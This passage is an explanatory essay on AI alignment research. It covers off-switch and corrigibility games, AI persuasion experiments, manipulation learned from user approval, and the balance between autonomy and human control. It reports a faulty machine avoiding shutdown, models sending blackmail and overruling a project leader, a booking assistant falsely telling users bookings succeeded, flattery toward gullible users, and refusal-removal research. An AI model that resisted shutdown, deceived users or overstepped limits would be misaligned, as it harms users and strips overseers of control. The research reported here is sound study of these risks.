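Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot permanently unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from whether she switches it off. If it could also learn this from her diary, it might disable its off switch, read the diary and then decide for itself.

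### When the machine's model of people is wrong

To judge whether a person's order is in her interest, a robot needs a model of what she wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a person's preferences from a series of her orders. With a correct model, it did better than a robot that obeyed every order, because it could ignore her mistakes. It also became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The more mistakes she made, the more she eventually gained from its disobedience, although her mistakes also slowed its learning.

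The researchers then tested robots whose models left out a few of the 10 features of each action that the person cared about. These robots were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. For example, suppose a household robot's model includes speed and cost but not noise. If its owner keeps telling it to use a slower, quieter method at night, the robot will infer that she is making a mistake.

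Robots with extra, irrelevant features in their models were more obedient than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include more features than they expect to need. Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot always obeys. For each order, the robot checks whether it would have chosen the same action after learning about the person from that order alone. If the answer is often no, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, a trial of 10 orders was enough to improve the performance of robots whose models lacked features.

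This check would not catch every error in a robot's software. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake could make a machine ignore orders. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is this way of learning what people want.) In the paper's example, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows what the risky action is worth and gives orders accordingly.

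There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the machine scores the bad outcome as +54 instead of −50. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person giving it orders says, because it scores both possible results above 1. In 5% of games, she loses 50 as a result. Even if she gained the maximum of 2 in every other game, her average result would be −0.6.

Adding a shutdown command makes no difference if the machine decides for itself whether to follow it. The faulty machine is uncertain what the person wants, as Russell recommends, but it concludes that it should carry on under every possibility it considers.

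Carey then supposes that engineers have hard-coded the machine to obey the shutdown command. The person can now order the safe action and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one, which gives her an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the point at which the command works if it can. Rewarding the machine for shutting down can also backfire, because a machine that works properly may then shut down to collect the reward.

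Carey wants shutdown to depend on a small, simple module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The machine would also need a reason to keep the module. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't show how to do it.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether such disobedience is a feature (citing Milli and colleagues) or a bug (citing Carey). The answer depends on whether the machine's model is right. Carey has the better argument about emergencies, because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about.

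Developers could instead train a machine to defer even when it is confident. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could produce lasting deference. In the simplified off-switch game, this would be like adding a bonus to the value of asking. Acting never beats asking by more than 10 times the rate at which people are wrong. If that rate is 5%, any bonus above 0.5 would make the robot prefer asking at every level of confidence. If the robot thinks the rate is 40%, the bonus would have to be above 4. A machine that thinks people are often wrong would therefore need a much stronger inclination to defer, and training might not produce one strong enough.

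### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows whether the action would be good for her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the person and the machine each know something the other doesn't. In one example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer has an old or new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each. Not running it is worth 0.

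| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes when she has the new system and no when she has the old one, for an average result of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant then sometimes runs code that fails harmlessly, but it never crashes her computer. So a machine that shares a perfectly rational person's goals may still do best by sometimes acting without asking her.

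Giving the person more information can make the machine ask less often. In another variant, the assistant always asked when the user knew only roughly which system she had. When she knew the exact version, the best strategy was for the assistant to ask about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average result rose from 1 to 1.33.

Garber and colleagues also show that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions without loss. A machine that understood people completely, and knew every other relevant fact they knew, would never need to ask them. But if the machine could tell people everything it had observed, it could always leave the decision to them. That would be difficult in practice, because software reviewers already get more code than they can read.

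Even when a machine knows about a danger, it may have no reason to ask a person before acting. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot about to pull an item off a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. Pulling the item would have an average payoff of −840, compared with +430 if the shelf were sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects a payoff of +49 and would approve the action. Asking would lower the payoff by 100, and the robot expects her to say yes anyway, so it goes ahead without asking and probably brings down the stack.

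The robot and the operator want the same thing, and she could have stopped it if it had asked. They fail because she wouldn't have treated the question as a warning. If they had agreed that the robot would ask only when it had found a hazard, she would have known to stop it. The model is artificial because its robot can only ask or go ahead, while a real robot could mention the bracket or refuse. But an operator who approves nearly every request can still teach a machine that asking her is pointless.

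### Knowing what people want and caring about it

In all these games, the machine's goal is to serve a person, although a mistake can distort that goal. Critics of the hopeful case think giving a machine this goal is harder than teaching it what people want. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, summed up this objection in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

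A superintelligent machine could know what its makers meant by their instructions and still keep making paper clips, because its goals gave no weight to what they meant. A con artist may likewise understand exactly what a lonely widower hopes for and still cheat him. Telling the machine to "do what we mean" would not help unless it was already motivated to follow that instruction. Its developers would have to give it this motivation while they could still correct it, and at that stage it might not understand people very well.

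There is also reason to expect machines to learn what people want more reliably than they learn to care about it. Training will correct a machine's false beliefs about people because they lead to wrong predictions, but a machine with bad goals can still predict people perfectly. Rewarding good behaviour may not fix those goals, because, as Ward notes, reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make the reward the agent's own goal.

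In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how to get a simple simulated agent to help someone. They based their experiment on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earned a reward for reaching a target quickly. In one layout, another figure was trapped in a vat off the agent's route, and agents trained only on this reward never rescued it. When the researchers added a reward based on the agent imagining the situation from the trapped figure's position, agents rescued it in 99.8% of episodes.

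Another version of the agent also imagined the consequences of its actions, but used this ability only to avoid breaking things, and it never rescued anyone in that layout. The agents helped only when the researchers also made the other figure's situation count towards the reward. These agents were far simpler than language models, which learn from text by people who often want to relieve suffering when they understand it. A language model may pick up some of that concern by learning to predict that text.

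If so, the machine's concern for people may be easy to remove. Arditi and colleagues stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, though the models could presumably still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The dispute over GPT-4

GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions about as well as an ordinary person. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers should therefore admit that one part of alignment was easier than they had expected.

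Barnett thought MIRI's earlier work had treated human values as very hard to specify in a form that developers could use. He was not claiming that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand those values. With GPT-4, developers could describe an outcome and ask how good it was, and the model would usually give a sensible answer. They might therefore use such a model to judge another system's plans, without writing down everything people care about.

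Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the older argument. He said MIRI had always been concerned with getting human values into a machine's preferences, and GPT-4 showed only that a machine could predict what people would say about those values. On this reading, the story of the burning building is about how much a wish has to specify, whether or not the device is clever enough to know that the mother should live.

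Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied that the hard part was finding concepts that would still lead to good results if a very powerful machine pursued them as far as it could. He said the hard part had never been knowing that someone should call an ambulance in an emergency. He also thought that choosing what a machine should pursue was a fairly small part of the alignment problem.

One of Barnett's critics recalled predicting in 2021 or 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than others, so GPT-4's answers didn't surprise him. Another participant pointed out that GPT-3 was already out by then, while Barnett was asking how people's views should have changed since 2007.

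The two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett mostly meant what people say they value when asked. MIRI's researchers were thinking more of what people would want if they knew much more and had reflected longer. Nobody has a list of correct answers for that, so it is hard to test whether a model's answers are right.

Barnett is right that developers now have a useful source of moral judgement they didn't have to write by hand. But GPT-4's good answers to ordinary questions are weaker evidence about the strange plans a much more capable machine might find. A model could be right about nearly every familiar case and still leave out something that matters in an unfamiliar one, as the robot that knew nothing about noise did. Yudkowsky is also right that a model's answers don't settle what motivates it.

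In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it. He finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its training in good behaviour carried over to new situations, but adds that this doesn't guarantee that machines smarter than people will be easy to align.

Barnett was writing about a chatbot, and later experiments with agents are less encouraging. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and sent the threat anyway. In the simulations of routine work, agents sometimes overstepped limits that were still in the text available to them. A model can evidently recognise that something is wrong or forbidden and still do it. But people who care about others sometimes do this too, so these failures don't show that the models care only about their tasks.

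### What would show that a machine cares

A questionnaire about ethics can test whether a model knows what people value, but not whether it cares. Researchers could instead give an agent a scored task and let it discover from a stray email that the easiest way to raise its score would harm someone its instructions don't mention. They would check separately whether the agent could predict the harm. If it could but harmed the person anyway, its understanding was not enough to stop it. If agents consistently gave up points to protect people in unfamiliar situations, even when they had reason to think nobody was checking, that would be some evidence that they cared.

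Researchers could also change the model's internal representation of what a person wants and see whether its plans change. A change alone wouldn't show that the model is trying to help, because a con artist's plans also depend on what his victim wants. Researchers would have to show that the plans changed in ways that helped the person, including when the model gained nothing by helping.

Even strong evidence that a model cared about people would not show that it would accept correction. The off-switch game suggests that a caring machine may overrule people when it is confident that it knows better. Deference therefore has to be tested separately, in cases where the model is sure it is right and someone with the authority to decide disagrees. The simulated training job studied by Lynch and colleagues came close to such a test. Models often overruled the project leader's final decision, though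 mostly openly, which gave the leader a chance to respond.

Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks, as the off-switch game predicts for a machine that is uncertain what its user wants, but it could also have learned this habit from examples. This behavior doesn't show what Claude Code would do if it were confident and the user were wrong.

Researchers usually learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures in a million uses. That estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it suspects a test. Newer Claude models have perfect scores on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, but researchers can't tell from those scores whether the models now care about the supervisor or have only learned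 not to blackmail him.

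## How a machine can use its understanding to influence people

A machine that leaves a decision to a person can still influence what the person decides. Suppose the coding assistant needs approval before it replaces a company's payment software. Its request could begin with the risks, or with the tests that passed, leaving the risks to the last paragraph. If the assistant can tell that the manager is tired and rarely reads to the end, it can predict which version the manager will approve. The off-switch game doesn't model this influence, because its robot can only ask a question and can't choose how to word it.

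### One ability with two uses

A doctor who notices that a patient is afraid of needles can use this to explain an injection gently, while someone selling a useless pill can use the same fear to win a customer. Both are predicting how the patient will react, which is why Ward describes theory of mind as "dual-use".

He lists four benefits of giving a machine theory of mind. The machine can better understand, predict and satisfy people's goals. It can also care about what people want as an end in itself, which requires representing their wants. It generally needs theory of mind to cooperate and communicate with people, and it could also use this ability to help people cooperate with each other, for example by settling a conflict.

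The same understanding of people can be put to good or bad use. For example, a mediator settling a quarrel between neighbours about a hedge has to work out the least that each would accept. A mediator who secretly favoured one neighbour would need the same information.

Deception depends on theory of mind, because it means trying to make someone believe something false. Ward's example is Cicero, a program Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. It told another player that it was slow to reply because it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

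### How well machines model people

The psychologists' tests that Ward reviewed gave mixed results, and the models tested are now old. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that models may have seen the test questions in training. In the best-known puzzle, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the model must predict where the owner will look for it. Many copies of this puzzle are online, so a model could answer correctly by recognising the pattern, without representing what anyone believes.

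*SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) supports this objection. In one of its stories, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly when asked whether the shopper was aware of the mould. But it was right only about half the time about what people in such stories would do next, and much less often about whether their behaviour was reasonable. Newer models that reasoned before answering did considerably better.

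Researchers have also tested whether a model can predict real choices. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues trained an open language model further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it then predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. Most of these choices were simple, such as picking between two gambles, so the result is only weak evidence that a model could predict how people behave in a quarrel or a marriage.

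Neither study settles whether machines really understand people, but a machine that can predict which sentence will persuade someone can use that sentence either way. Real understanding would matter more in unusual situations, where a learned pattern is more likely to fail.

### Contests with champions and canvassers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with either a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

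The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The table shows how many points on the scale each group moved people's opinions, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

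| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters tried again after spending eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

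In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for that charity for years. They increased the average donation by about 7p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

These effects faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change many minds permanently, but nobody has tested the effect of talking to the same persuasive system every day.

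### Knowing the person or having more to say

AI had an advantage in these contests. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of the AI's advantage. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those that made more claims changed opinions more. This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but slowing the AI also changed the length, timing and content of its messages, so the experiment can't isolate that effect. The contest also partly tested typing speed, because people couldn't paste in prepared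 text or type while waiting for a reply, both of which a real campaign would allow.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, directly tested whether models are more persuasive when they have information about the person they are talking to. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and some had training that also used details such as age and party. This personalisation added 0.43 points on average, while a typical conversation moved people's opinions by about nine points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive.

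So most of the measured effect came from fluent, detailed arguments rather than from knowledge of the individual. But the study measured only how much more persuasive a model becomes when it is told about someone in advance. Every model could also learn about its listener during the conversation and adapt its replies. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people about 41% more than a 200-word written message did. Adapting to the listener may account for some of that difference, and the rest may come from having more room for arguments.

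Researchers could test how much a model's understanding of an individual adds to its influence by giving some people replies that the model had written for somebody else with the same opinion. If those replies worked nearly as well, that understanding would be contributing little. The result would apply only to strangers discussing policy for a few minutes, because no model in these studies had the kind of personal information that a companion app has after someone has talked to it about their divorce every evening for a year.

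More worryingly, models in the 2025 study became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that makes many claims runs out of true ones that support its case.

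People in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing false claims. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of them were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

### How training on approval produces manipulation

In those experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model can learn to manipulate people without anyone telling it to.

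Researchers started with a small open model that already had safety training. The model talked to users, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the cycle with the new version. Replies vary at random, so occasionally one was slightly more flattering or less honest than usual. If users liked it, the next version produced more replies of that kind, and some of those went a little further. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles.

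In one setting, the model was supposed to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those who wanted encouragement.

The model also learned which users to target. The researchers made only 2% of the users in the second setting gullible and had the rest reward good advice. The model kept giving good advice to nearly everyone but encouraged the gullible users.

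Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 20 approve only of encouragement and 980 approve only of honest advice. A model that is honest with everyone gets 980 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000 by giving each group what it approves of. If a model can't tell them apart, training on approval makes it honest with everyone, because most users reward honesty. If it understands people well enough to tell them apart, the same training teaches it to encourage the 20 instead of being honest with them.

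Standard tests for flattery and abusive language mostly failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant began to discourage people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

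This study shows that a model can become manipulative even if its developer isn't malicious and the model didn't start out intending to deceive anyone. It doesn't show how often this happens in real products, because the researchers used other language models to simulate the users and chose situations where they expected problems.

### What has happened with real users

A milder version of this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

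Before the release, a few expert testers felt that OpenAI's updated model was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it about three days later. The users' approval was a poor reason to think the update was safe, because that approval was part of the problem. OpenAI had combined several changes, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings alone contributed.

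Flattery has also appeared outside that update. *Who's in Charge?* examined a week of conversations with Claude in December 2025 and found signs in about one in 2,000 that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality. Claude rarely invented the false belief. More often it endorsed what the user already suspected, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user came back with a more elaborate version. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

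*Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for people's well-being, describes how ordinary kindness can have this effect. Someone who is losing touch with reality says they are frightened, and the assistant tells them their feelings make sense. The person takes this as confirmation that their fears are true. Relatives who later read such exchanges said the person had come to count the supportive language as part of the evidence for those fears.

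Many people like being agreed with. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery and found that about 10% were positive about it. One user who identified as a mental health professional defended ChatGPT's affirming style. Only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust. These percentages reflect what people chose to post, so they don't measure how many users were helped or harmed.

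### When influence helps

The same ability can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

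The model addressed the reasons each person had given, as a patient friend would, which is a different kind of personalisation from knowing someone's age and political party. But the method doesn't depend on the conclusion being true. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, also led by Costello, in which language models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories.

Machines have also helped people who disagree find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described one such system in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), drawing on experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one it expected to have the most overall support. It then revised that statement in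 response to the members' criticisms. Members preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

The 56% is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no preference, and the mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The system is still the clearest case of a machine using a model of each person's views to serve all of them. Its weakness, shared with training on thumbs-up ratings, is that it aims for approval, which a statement can win by being vague about whatever the group disagrees on.

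### Would the person endorse the influence?

An AI can help or manipulate someone using the same prediction and even the same words, so technique alone doesn't distinguish the two. A better test is whether the person would approve of the influence after learning how it worked. Someone who gave up a conspiracy theory would probably not mind that the AI had looked for the weakest points in their evidence, but the traveller with no booking would certainly object on learning that the assistant had lied because users dislike bad news.

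The test gives sensible answers in cases like these, but it assumes that somebody can explain how the influence works. Nobody yet knows why making more claims changes more minds. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a long list might only make the case look strong. Many people would accept being persuaded in the first way but resent the second. If the machine supplies the explanation, it can use its skill at persuasion to make its influence sound acceptable. And someone who has left such judgements to a machine for years may be out of practice at making them.

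The test also fails when the influence changes what the person endorses. Ward notes that methods for learning people's preferences usually assume the preferences stay fixed, although talking to an AI system may change them. This can give a machine a reason to change them. Suppose an assistant's score depends on how satisfied its user is, and the user wants close friends, which are hard to find. The assistant could help her meet people, or it could gradually lead her to prefer its own company. If the second approach worked, she might sincerely endorse it.

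Asking what someone would have said beforehand doesn't solve this. A woman who joins a cult and a woman who leaves one may both be glad of the change afterwards, and both might have been horrified by the idea a year earlier. If we judge the influence by how each woman feels afterwards, we have to approve of what the cult did, but if we judge it by what she would have said beforehand, we have to condemn the friend who helped the other woman leave.

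Most people would tell the two apart by looking at how the change happened: whether what she heard was true, whether she could hear from people who disagreed, and whether she was free to walk away. An outsider can check these things without relying on her endorsement. These checks work fairly well for beliefs about facts, but they help less with the assistant and the lonely user, since the assistant might never lie to her or stop her from going out.

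Sometimes the person who might endorse a machine's influence is not the person being influenced. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who had Claude write their romantic messages, in some cases over more than 100 exchanges, with advice on how many hours to wait before replying and which psychological tactics to use. Those users knew how the messages worked and kept asking for more, but the recipients had no chance to object.

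## What would make the change good or bad for humans

Systems with more autonomy could bring much larger benefits than help with romantic messages, but they may again harm people other than those who benefit.

### What people stand to gain

Someone with type 1 diabetes has to keep their blood sugar within a safe range, even while asleep. A closed-loop insulin pump measures blood sugar every few minutes and adjusts the dose without needing the user's approval. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) tested one. The 112 people who used it increased their time in the target range from 61% to 71%, a gain of more than two hours a day. The 56 people who used a sensor and a pump without this automation stayed at 59%.

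The pump needs a lot of operational autonomy so that its user doesn't have to wake up every few minutes to approve a dose. It needs no goal autonomy, because people chose the target range. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars also needs a lot of operational autonomy but no goal autonomy. A radio signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach it, so an operator can't steer it around a rock in time. In its first Martian year, the rover's own navigation software assessed 88% of the distance it drove. The rover also has some material independence, because it carries a nuclear power source and operates without anyone to repair it, but scientists still choose where it goes.

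Other gains don't require full autonomy. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted breast scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. Doctors found 29% more cancers than with the usual method and had 44% fewer readings to do. At least one radiologist still looked at every scan, so the AI made no diagnosis on its own.

Research falls somewhere in between. In October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight kinds of calculation, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The model proposed a design, got a score from an automatic evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of the results were at least ten times better than published designs. This is the company's own account, and the problem is one that a computer can score. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026),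 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects much more, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. That is a forecast by someone who sells AI. Even if he is right, people could still choose which diseases AI works on.

It is hard to find a benefit that requires a machine to choose its own final goals. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) says that robots that set their own learning goals could cope better with vague instructions or unfamiliar places, but it describes open-ended learning for its own sake as remote from what applied robotics needs. Even a probe at the nearest star, which would receive answers from Earth more than eight years after sending its questions, could follow a mission that its makers had chosen.

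### Five conditions

Whether people gain on balance depends on the system's goals, whether people can still correct it or take it out of use, and whether its autonomy grows no faster than the evidence that it can be trusted. It also depends on who controls the system, who shares the gains, and whether people keep their skills and bargaining power.

The aim matters because a capable system applies it to every decision, so a small mistake in the aim does damage thousands of times. Van Lier and colleagues think nobody can remove such mistakes entirely. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone. A longer list of values is less vague but contains more conflicts. Values also change, and engineers may fail to teach a machine all the exceptions. The researchers therefore want designers to limit and justify the remaining risk, and to stay open to revising their assessment of it. They compare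 this to designing a playground, where children will fall whatever the designer does, but the designer can limit how far they fall and make the ground softer.

People also need to be able to correct a system, because a wrong aim does harm until someone notices and stops it. A playground is acceptable because a fall does little harm and the owner can close the slide the next day. In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews ran to their stations. Mitchell and colleagues recount that people prevented a disaster by checking one warning system against another. They could do this because they had the authority to ignore the computer and an independent source of information, without which an off-switch is much less useful.

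The more harm a serious error would do, the less autonomy a given safety record supports. Suppose a system makes n decisions under supervision without a serious error. If future decisions resemble those, its serious error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, as with the safety tests described earlier. If it then makes m decisions a month alone, and each serious error causes a loss of L, the expected loss is at most about 3mL/n a month. If each error caused ten times the loss, the system would need a record ten times as long to make the same number of unsupervised decisions with the same limit on expected loss.

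Rapid progress makes such records go out of date. If time horizons double every four months, a model released at the end of a six-month trial will have a time horizon about 2.8 times that of the model in the trial (2^(6/4)). The new model may well be safer, but the trial doesn't show that.

People could still lose even if all these conditions held, because a system that obeys its owner perfectly gives the owner more power. A machine that accepts correction is therefore safe for the public only if the right people can correct it. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power if machines replaced those people and were loyal only to the group. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that people could lose control of the future to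 AI, or that a single person or company could gain too much power, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

The effect on people also depends on who shares the gains. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers get 60. AI doubles production to 200, but workers now get only 20% of it, or 40 units. Workers are a third poorer even though production doubled and every machine did what its owner wanted. Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else, and past industrial revolutions turned out better where workers had bargaining rights and social insurance. But people are more likely to get such policies if someone still needs their work or their votes.

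People may also have to defend their right to make decisions. Krook expects institutions to start favouring machines' decisions once those are usually better. For example, an insurer might charge a doctor more for overruling the software. He compares people in such a world to the "happy slaves" that slave owners described in the American South. The comparison is poor for someone who gladly lets software book their flights, but it fits better if that person can no longer refuse. That is likely to happen once nobody remembers how to do the job and nobody has the power to insist on doing it.

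### Two hospitals with the same system

Suppose two hospitals buy the same AI system to order supplies and schedule shifts. At the first, managers ask nurses, doctors and patients what it should aim for. They settle on enough trained staff on every ward, then reasonable hours, then low costs. In its first month, the system stops restocking a snakebite antidote that nobody has used for three years. A pharmacist notices, reverses the decision and adds a rule about emergency drugs.

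Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to order supplies and plan staff rotas. Staff approve every order at first. If the system makes no serious error in the next 3,000 orders, its error rate is probably below one in 1,000. If a bad order for gloves or bandages costs $2,000, letting the system place 500 such orders a month without approval then risks an expected loss of at most about $1,000 a month. A bad rota in intensive care could do $1 million worth of harm. Even if the same error rate applied to rotas, which it may not, 30 of them a month would risk an expected loss of up to about $30,000, so a senior nurse continues to approve them.

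The first hospital uses half of its savings to hire more nurses. It also keeps eight of its planners, who run two wards by hand every month to stay in practice.

The second hospital belongs to a company that tells the system to keep costs as low as the law allows. The system complies, and nurses learn their shifts the night before. Ward managers can overrule it, but each change counts against them in their performance reviews, so they soon stop. The company hands every ward to the system in the same week because a competitor has done so. It pays the savings to its shareholders and dismisses its planners. When nurses threaten to strike, the system arranges temporary replacements within minutes.

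Then a flood closes the region's main medical warehouse. The system has never dealt with anything like it and keeps sending orders there. At the first hospital, the planners phone other suppliers, and things are nearly normal after four days. The second hospital cancels operations for three weeks, because nobody there knows whom to call.

A kinder aim would have spared the second hospital's nurses, but the hospital would still have been in a weak bargaining position. Suppose the system saves each hospital $8 million a year before its licence fee, and going back to human planners would cost the first hospital $2 million and the second $12 million. If each considered only next year's budget, the first would pay up to $10 million to keep the system, and the second up to $20 million. The company that sells the system could therefore charge the second hospital far more than the system saves, even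 if the system worked perfectly and aimed to help every patient.

### Forbidding full autonomy or extending it slowly

Mitchell and colleagues, who argue against fully autonomous agents, examined how more autonomy would affect the values people hope agents will serve, such as privacy, efficiency and safety. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people give up control, and found no clear benefit from giving up all of it. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could make up for human error and help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a machine with general intelligence could do this work while people keep some control.

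This answer fits the cases above, in which people set the goal every time. But the analysis is based on reasoning rather than measurement. It also finds that some benefits, such as help with a wider range of tasks, grow with autonomy, and it doesn't show why they would stop growing just before the highest level. The case for a ban is stronger if it is based on how bad the worst outcomes could be.

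In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments against full autonomy, ranging from the risk of human extinction to the risk of lost jobs, and answer six objections. One objection, based on Kant, is that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical, because acting autonomously means following universal moral principles. Adewumi and colleagues reply that people are autonomous and still wage wars. They also consider the objection that companies already test their models and train them to follow written principles, and reply that models have misbehaved anyway.

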